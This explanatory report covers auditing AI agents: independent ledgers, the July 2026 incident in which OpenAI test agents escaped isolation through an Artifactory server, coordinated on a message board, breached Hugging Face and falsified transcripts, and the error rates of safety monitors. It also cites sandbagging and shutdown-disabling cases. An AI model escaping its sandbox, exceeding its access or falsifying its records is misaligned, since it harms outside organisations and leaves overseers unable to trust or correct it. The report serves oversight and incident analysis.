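A second writer adds little technical overhead. The one in *Hearsay* has about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format, and the proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond. The ledger has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but in practice it took 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Somebody also has to update the comparison rules whenever a harness changes its format.

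Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle. A full ledger duplicates everything the agent read and wrote, which in a law firm includes clients' papers. Zhao would keep only the fields the decision rule needs, and limit access and retention. Those fields would be enough to apply a rule about recipients, but not to detect a changed sentence in a transcript.

### What still escapes

A second writer has no record of actions that bypass it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An agent on an employee's laptop would have many more routes. For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway on hardware that lets an outsider verify which software it is running, and so check that nobody has modified the gateway.

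The comparison in *Hearsay* also cannot detect invented prompts. It skips the prompts that a harness writes because no independent party recorded what the user asked for. A false record could therefore include an instruction to delete the folder that the user never gave, shifting the blame from the agent to the user. Preventing this would require a separate log of what the user typed.

The ledger also covers the final tool output poorly. It contains the exit code of the process but not the text of the output, and one of the two alterations that the software missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was to a final tool output. If a run ended with a command that listed the files it had deleted, a harness could shorten the list without leaving a trace in the ledger.

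*Hearsay* also covers a narrow range of work. Its tasks all concern code and last at most seven minutes, and one team operated everything. The deliberate falsification used a single harness that completes its work in one turn. Long runs with several agents would produce more retries, summaries and cut-off messages, each of which can look like an omission, so the false-alarm rate could well be higher in those runs.

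Finally, the operator usually runs the second writer too. In *Hearsay*, the operator could have rewritten the ledger, and only the provider's copies would have exposed it. A client or regulator who distrusts the operator needs a record from somebody else, such as the provider or the company that received the email. A company that runs agents on its own models has no outside provider, so it would have to send checkpoints of its ledger to another party as the run proceeds. Even those would show only that the ledger hadn't changed since, and an outsider would still have to trust the company to have recorded everything.

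## Tracing an alert to its cause in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after the attack ended, when some of its records turned out to match some of Hugging Face's.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant each agent to work in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got around the isolation by misusing Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet through it and used it as a message board. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the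 rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Alerts and responses

| Date | What responders had | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert about port sweeps (scans for reachable network services) inside the research environment | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
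| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed, then an unauthorised user, repositories and plugins on the server | Administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of a security incident | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about that data |
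| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security alert about unusual identity-related activity involving Artifactory | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, with no known connection to Hugging Face | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used | OpenAI's agents might have carried out the attack | Contacted Hugging Face, compared findings and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

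Responders traced the June alert to the right test and found the message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue, and OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another internal team had noticed similar activity in late May. If someone had attached the June finding to Artifactory itself, the people investigating that server in July might have seen it.

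In July, engineers addressed Artifactory's weaknesses by removing a shared credential, blocking the vulnerable paths and restricting the requests agents could make. These changes did not affect the agents' tendency to look for a way out. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the replacement server came online.

OpenAI's account lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, so it lists none during the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. The 19 July alert concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Some of these agents ran on a different research model and used key material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory. Responders connected the alert to Hugging Face only by tracing stored files back to earlier runs.

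Five and a half hours passed between that alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials, but a reviewer who relies on the tool's records from that afternoon should know that the agents had them.

### What OpenAI says it missed

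OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It did not respond sooner partly because its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work, so research runs like these received less attention.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period.

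OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the run of 27 June should have stopped if the alert had counted as severe. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real and disagreed, in effect, only about how much it mattered.

### How the two investigations met

While investigating the July 19 alert, OpenAI's responders found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored publicly on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account where agents had been storing data, credentials and code. The responders preserved the account's contents, found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted Hugging Face.

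Three details then matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident.
- The hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the same Organization 1 account.

OpenAI says the matching credentials made it possible that both companies were investigating one incident, and treats the other two matches as further support. This caution seems right, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. The Organization 1 account belonged to a user whose credential had also leaked, so an investigator who had only the account name might have suspected an innocent person. The match on the hostname of an internal OpenAI server is much harder to explain as a coincidence, and the three matches together make an unrelated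 intruder unlikely.

Neither company's records were enough on their own. The files that OpenAI recovered showed that its agents held the credentials, but not that anyone had used them to break in. Hugging Face could establish that an intruder had used its credentials and that the trail involved an OpenAI server, but it couldn't tell whether the intruder was an employee, a criminal who had taken over the server, or a model taking a test. Although neither company had planned it, Hugging Face had kept a second record of what OpenAI's agents did.

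The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but at that point OpenAI was asking whether the incident had harmed it. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname, asking whether any of the traffic came from OpenAI might have revealed the link three days sooner.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI also let outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

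They had two main sources. The first was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts for the early visits. It chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. For 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found only three of the writers. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

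OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the board's location, including some of the earlier ones. This time, the investigators' software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that posted them, and another six only to an agent. Without this test, the investigators would have drawn their conclusions from less than a third of the activity.

The test compares the two records in only one direction, from the board to the transcripts. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board could be missing from both. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, though the investigators think this was a small part of the total.

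The board may not be intact either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems running Artifactory. The investigators found attempts to delete or edit messages but none that succeeded, and they consider serious alteration unlikely. However, they did not have the transcripts from 19 July, when the agents were most able to alter the board.

### Reconstructing who did what, and when

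The names on the board did not reliably show who had written a message, because agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent posted under another's name by mistake. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 had published a key by the end of that day. The investigators could identify most writers more directly by finding the transcript action that created each message.

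The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had read a clock or received a dated reply. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the test drew more heavily on stretches with many known times. The estimates are good enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but they could mislead where the order of two actions matters and few nearby times are known.

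OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the board to about 23:00. By the latter account, an agent created test folders on Artifactory and realised seven hours later that folder names could carry messages. OpenAI's entry probably records the creation of a test folder rather than the first message. The server would have recorded both in the same way, so only the agent's reasoning distinguishes them.

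The main counts also need their definitions:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July |
| More than 70,000 messages and files | What those agents posted there |
| About 700 agents | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for instance by searching for exposed credentials |
| At least 96 transcripts | Those with false entries, out of about 1,300 examined |

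The 700 figure therefore doesn't mean that 700 agents each broke into Hugging Face's systems. A language model did the classifying, and the investigators checked only part of its work.

### False entries in the transcripts

In 96 of the transcripts examined, about 7%, an agent had made a recorded command or its output differ from what had happened. The examined transcripts had been selected for message-board or intrusion activity, so the percentage can't be applied to all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests, or to ordinary use of its models.

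The count of 96 is a minimum for the selected transcripts, because the investigators know of cases their search missed, including one by the agent that founded the board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the false entries. The ones the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but they accept that they could have missed more skilful falsification. They found no case in which an agent changed an entry after it was written.

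The agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. OpenAI was not running such a check. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they altered transcripts to fool this scorer, and none mentioned deceiving a person. But they falsified the records because they expected the records to count against them, and a safety monitor that reads the same transcripts would give them the same reason to do so.

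The two reports seem to conflict on how far the falsification went. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's statement appears in a discussion of the models' behavior in training, so it may not apply to the July tests. Alternatively, OpenAI's graders may read a different log. Neither report settles which explanation is correct. Until OpenAI identifies the logs it means, a reviewer should assume that agents could alter the transcripts of these runs.

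### Using one of the models involved as an analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case. Its review suggested that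 the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

They did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, and now it was reading those agents' messages. Having another developer's model read some of the transcripts would have been a useful check, though that model might share some of the same weaknesses.

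This caveat affects one of the report's main conclusions. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test, but the investigators think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their evidence includes a model's classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

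The reports agree much more on why the agents started looking for a way to cheat. Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also says that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The outside investigators did not examine training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

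### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These covered the models and their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and ExploitGym's role. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access after the incident.

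OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

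These terms fall well short of the independence expected of a professional auditor. The company under investigation chose the period covered, supplied the evidence and could cut text from the report, and it will decide whether to invite the same investigators back. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

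In OpenAI's favour, it supplied much more data when the first transcripts turned out to be incomplete, and the published findings are unflattering. The report is good evidence of what the agents did on the message board, because the investigators compared two large records and published how well they matched.

The investigation provides almost no check on OpenAI's own conduct. Its agreed scope excluded how the company investigated and responded, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The history of the alerts, including the 27 June decision to let the run continue, therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account. To verify it, an outside reviewer would need the original alerts, the responders' notes from that day and their messages, which would show whether they passed on what they had found.

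## How often the detector is right

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the July attack more than a day early. That claim is only about whether the monitor catches real incidents. Anyone who has to act on a flag also needs to know how many of the monitor's flags are wrong, especially when there isn't enough evidence in the records to decide the case.

### From error rates to precision

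Three measures describe a detector's accuracy:

- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real violations that the detector flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

A developer can measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate on a collection of test cases. Precision is what a reviewer with a flag in hand needs, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are violations. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, correct flags make up *s* × *b* of all cases and false alarms make up *f* × (1 − *b*). Therefore:

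precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its trial and stopped six of 500 harmless calls, which gives an *s* of 1 and an *f* of 0.012. If an agent made 10,000 tool calls and 10 of them broke a rule, Aegis would, at those rates, stop all 10 along with about 120 of the 9,990 harmless calls. Of its roughly 130 flags, 10 would be correct, a precision of just under 8%.

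| Violations in 10,000 calls | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 119 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 108 | 90% |

In the trial, 48 of the 54 calls that Aegis stopped were attacks, a precision of 89%. But about one in eleven of all calls was an attack, which would be an alarming rate for a working agent. Aegis also delays 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This is fast enough to check every harmless query, which encourages operators to use it where violations are rare.

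A flag with a precision of nearly 8% is still useful if the probability of a violation was only 0.1% before the flag. That increase is a good reason for a person to look at the call, but not to suspend the agent.

### What 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls leave open

A detector that misses 6% of attacks would still catch 48 in a row about one time in twenty. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A detector that catches all 48 attacks in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 6%.

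Six false alarms in 500 calls give a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate of about 0.4% to 2.6%. In the example of 10,000 calls, that means 44 to 260 false alarms, with precision falling from 19% at the low end to 4% at the high end.

Tests must be much larger when violations are rare. A detector's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the base rate, here 0.1%, if at least half of its flags are to be correct. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. Even then, the result would apply only to traffic like the test cases.

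### What a validation record contains

The flag record for tx-23 names the monitor's version and threshold. A separate validation record should document how that version performed at that threshold. For the law firm's monitor, it might look like this, again with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Approval monitor 2.4, with the exact release and settings of its model |
| Rule and threshold | P-7, version 3; flags from 0.80 |
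| Sample and source | 600 emails with attachments from January 2026: 400 to outside lawyers and 200 to courts, with violations deliberately over-represented |
| Labelling rule | A violation is an email for which the complete grant log holds no valid grant |
| Labellers | Two people working separately; they agreed on 594 of 600 emails, and a third decided the rest |
| Results for lawyers | Flagged 18 of 20 violations and 4 of 380 compliant emails |
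| Results for courts | Flagged 5 of 10 violations and 6 of 190 compliant emails |
| Date | 10 February 2026 |

The monitor's sensitivity is 77% overall, 90% on emails to lawyers and 50% on emails to courts. The agent sent tx-23 to a press address, and the sample has no such emails, so these figures are little help in judging the flag on it.

The labellers agreed on 99% of the emails, but they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance if each had marked a random 5% as violations. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.99 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

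When people often disagree about the right label, nobody can measure a detector's accuracy precisely. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used language models as judges. In one, the agreement between a panel of models and clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but clinicians' agreement with each other was only 0.43. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts. Li and colleagues warn that a judge from the same model family as the system it assesses may have the same knowledge gaps, and that accurate judgement and shared ignorance can produce the same agreement scores.

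An operator can trade misses for false alarms by moving the detector's threshold or choosing a stricter setting. *Parallax* (2026) reports results for a shield for agents' tool calls at two settings. The default blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls, while the strictest blocked all 280 attacks and 36% of the legitimate calls. If 10 of 10,000 calls were violations, the strictest setting would raise about 3,600 false alarms. The default's false-positive rate could still be 6%, because the test included only 50 legitimate calls. Both results are for the shield after its developers had closed earlier gaps with new rules and 17 new patterns. If the same test cases had revealed those gaps, the shield would probably do worse on new attacks.

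### One score from six sources

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, shows how much a single score can hide. One part uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to test whether a method can find excess privileges, which are capabilities that an agent has but doesn't need for its task.

The benchmark scores each method by F1, which is 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). One method combines five fixed rules based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. For comparison, another simply flags every capability. Zhao gives the results for each source:

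| Source | Basis of the labels | F1, flagging everything | F1, five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Language models | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| crewai | Language models | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| sweagent | Capabilities an agent had but did not use in a run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| mcp | Language models | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| synthetic | Excess capabilities added on purpose | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| injecagent | Relabelling from a roster | 0.750 | 0.961 |
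| All six | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The rules have a pooled score of 0.654, but their scores on individual sources range from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources flagging everything does slightly better. Much of the variation comes from the base rate, the share of capabilities that are excess. Flagging everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so its scores imply that roughly 8% of the n8n capabilities are excess, compared with 62% of the synthetic ones. Overall, the rules find 91% of the excess capabilities, which together with the pooled score implies a precision of about 51%, compared with about 43% for flagging everything.

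The injecagent row looks best but is the least trustworthy, because the capability that the task needs always comes first in the list in these configurations. Zhao and colleagues found that a rule that uses only the list order identifies all 510 excess capabilities from this source with no false alarms. That rule would be useless on any other list, so a high score on this source may reflect how the data was assembled.

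A detector's measured accuracy also depends on how the test cases were labelled. For sweagent, a capability counts as excess if the agent didn't use it in one recorded run, although the agent might need it in the next. For the three sources labelled by language models, a capability counts as excess only if two models agree, so either of those models would have perfect sensitivity if tested. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a different model, which scored 0.695 against 0.648 for the rules on the configurations that both judged. If a validation record doesn't name the labelling models, readers can't tell whether the detector helped label its own test cases.

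### False alarms that were not false

A detector can also look worse than it is when it detects things the labels don't cover. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, took questions with source passages and changed one fact in the passages. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Three language models answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three then judged every answer against the original passages.

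Each label recorded only whether the answer had repeated the planted error, but the judges had to report any factual error. Measured against the labels, the judges made 1,139 correct detections and raised 209 false alarms, a precision of about 84%.

A person reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. For example, one answer avoided the planted error about the US securities regulator but attributed an accounting rule to the regulator that the source attributes to another body. The judge was right to flag it, but under the label the flag counted as a mistake.

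Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer rather than at random, and only one person reviewed them. They calculate that up to about 12% of such cases could still be genuine false alarms, but this bound applies only to cases like those reviewed, not to all 209.

The same mismatch could easily affect safety monitors. Suppose the firm sets its monitor to report any breach of its rules but labels the test emails only for missing grants. If the monitor flags an approved email because the attachment contains another client's papers, the validation record will list a useful flag as an error. An operator who then raised the threshold to reduce such "errors" would make the monitor worse.

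By contrast, in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a blind human review rejected all 31 raw findings of an automated checker. An operator therefore can't assume that apparent false alarms are mostly real detections, or the reverse, until people have reviewed a sample of its own detector's flags.

### Published figures for monitors in use

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether a risky action can go ahead. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags.

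| Test | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, in real traffic from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These figures don't include precision. If 10 in every 10,000 calls were dangerous, the two stages together would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, for a precision of 17%. The fast filter alone would block nine dangerous calls and about 850 harmless ones, for a precision of 1%.

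The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be roughly 8% to 30%. The 17% figure may also be too low, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may well miss more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This is worrying for a monitor like the law firm's, because the dispute over tx-23 is about whether a chat confirmation counts as approval.

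*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left the user's authorisation ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results for 253 actions:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 27 | 115 |
| Harmless actions | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocked dangerous and harmless actions at almost the same rate, so on these tasks a block gave practically no information about whether an action was dangerous. Its precision was 55%, about the same as the share of all actions that were dangerous (56%).

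These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The tasks were unusually hard, a Claude model supplied the labels with some human verification, and the misses include actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier, such as file edits within a project. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Still, an operator whose users tend to give vague instructions should expect a miss rate far above 17%.

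Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a further test, in which the company slipped one dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). So a detector with a substantial miss rate can still be much better than people who approve prompts all day. The comparison doesn't apply to a reviewer who examines one flag with the records open.

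The August article gives no new false-positive rate. It cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each call had a 0.4% chance of a false block, about 10% of 26-call sessions would contain at least one false block. The number of blocks is therefore evidence of usefulness only if somebody checks how many were correct.

Another result in the article comes closer to measuring precision. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The pipeline may have flagged the other sessions for milder problems or different reasons, so these percentages don't measure its precision, but they suggest that a flag is weak evidence of serious harm.

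OpenAI's figures for its monitor of internal coding agents are harder to use. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts were caused by OpenAI's own staff testing the monitor. False alarms of moderate severity therefore affected at most about one run in 10,000, which is very low, but precision can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 1,000 alerts were correct. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but like Anthropic's 52 actions, those are cases that somebody had noticed.

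### Why a validation record expires

The most obvious reason to repeat the tests is a change to the detector. Before the August announcement, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this figure does not apply to real traffic. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An operator who tests a new version only on attacks the old one missed would not find these new misses.

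A detector's precision can also change while its software stays the same. If a better agent commits two violations in 10,000 calls instead of ten, the precision in the Aegis example falls from 7.7% to 1.6%, even with the same error rates. Judging by the differences between CatchBench's sources, new kinds of task can change the error rates too. None of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed had tested whether the judge's performance was stable over time.

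The date in a validation record is useful only if there is also a rule for when the record expires. A sensible rule would require new tests at fixed intervals and after any change to the policy, the agent, or the detector's model, prompt, threshold or inputs.

### Looking for misses among unflagged runs

Reviewing flags can show how many are wrong, but not how many violations the detector missed. To estimate that, the operator can draw a random sample of unflagged cases and have people label them. Mixing in some flagged cases, without telling the labellers which are which, helps keep them from assuming the unflagged ones are harmless.

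Dividing the number of misses in the sample by the share of unflagged cases that the labellers reviewed gives an estimate of all missed violations. In the Aegis example, 9,870 of the 10,000 calls raise no flag. If labellers review 300 of these and find two violations, the estimate is about 66 missed violations. The detector caught only 10, so its estimated sensitivity would be 13%.

Even if the sample contains no violations, by the rule of three up to 1% of the unflagged calls, or about 99, could still be violations, so the sensitivity could be as low as 9%. When violations are this rare, a random sample can reveal a very bad detector, but people would have to read almost all of the unflagged calls to establish a sensitivity of 90%.

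The operator can sample more heavily from calls that scored just below the threshold, then weight each group by its size. This usually finds more misses for the same reviewing effort, but it does little to catch violations that the detector scored near zero. Planted violations can fill part of that gap, though they may be easier to detect than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the synthetic cases and 17% of the real ones, although the two sets also covered different kinds of action.

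For a rule like P-7, the firm can do better by comparing every delivery in the mail gateway's log with the authorisation server's grants, listing the month's violations and counting how many the monitor flagged. The count will be complete except where one of the logs has a gap, such as the lost hour around tx-31. For rules about meaning, the firm would have to rely on human readers and accept a much less certain estimate.

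## Rerunning the behaviour and judging intent

The firm can find unapproved emails by comparing two logs, but neither log records whether an agent acted in bad faith. Suppose the monitor had flagged tx-23 with the words "deliberately evaded approval". The records are enough to establish whether the agent sent the file without a grant. But "deliberately" describes a disposition, a tendency that would show up in other situations too, and the transcript of one run rarely contains enough evidence to establish that. The same is true of labels such as "deceptive" or "deliberately underperforming".

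### One act, several explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, calls a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. The remedy depends on which it was. If a model deletes the code that monitors it because it was trying to make the software faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

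The post describes two runs in which the same act has different explanations. In one, a model has instructions to pay a stranger whose email address differs by one letter from that of a friend it is supposed to repay. In the other, the model repays the friend, and the researchers then edit its transcript to show the stranger's address throughout, so both transcripts end with money going to the wrong address.

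The post also lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one test, the model DeepSeek R1 appeared to do badly at mathematics on purpose, but it had often read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to underperform. In another test, models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their problems, but stopped doing so once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. The post collects these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour turns out to be innocent.

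A single run can also make a model look better than it is. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic later published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth it had since found. In one of them, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns.

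### Three ways to repeat a run

"Rerunning" can mean three different things, and each requires the operator to have kept different material:

| Method | What the operator must have kept | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying stored outputs | Every model response and tool result, in order, and the harness version | Whether the recorded responses lead the harness to the recorded actions |
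| Re-executing from a saved environment | The files and system state at the starting point, the full input to the model, the model version and its sampling settings, and working tools or their stored responses | Whether the behaviour can happen again |
| Resampling many times | The same material, with access to the same model version for as long as the test lasts | How often the behaviour happens from that starting point |

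In a replay, software feeds the model's stored responses to the harness instead of running the model again. When the harness reaches the response behind event 612, it should produce the same call to `send_email`. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the harness has changed. Because the model doesn't run, a replay can't show why it wrote the call. A replay also can't distinguish a forged response from a real one.

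*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder built for this purpose. It stores each run in a "Run Capsule" and seals it with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. It offers several replay modes with different guarantees, including a "mocked" mode that uses stored model responses. In tests of that mode, NovaFabric made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because it could not yet substitute stored tool results. The capsules included every expected model call but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the scenarios required.

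These figures come from the system's own author, and no independent party has yet tried to verify an exported capsule. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reported in October 2026 that a newer version can replay recorded results for some tools and stops with an error if the replay differs from the record. The report presents no new experiments, so the two-in-ten result is still the only measurement.

Re-execution means running the model again, and the second run may differ from the first even if nothing else has changed, because a model picks each token partly at random. The operator has to restore the client's folder as it was on 6 March and connect the agent to a simulated mail gateway so that it doesn't send the file again. The folder can't be restored from a hash. The warning-shot post gives the transcript and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum. If the agent used live outside services, a language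 model may have to imitate their replies, and an unrealistic reply could change what the agent does next.

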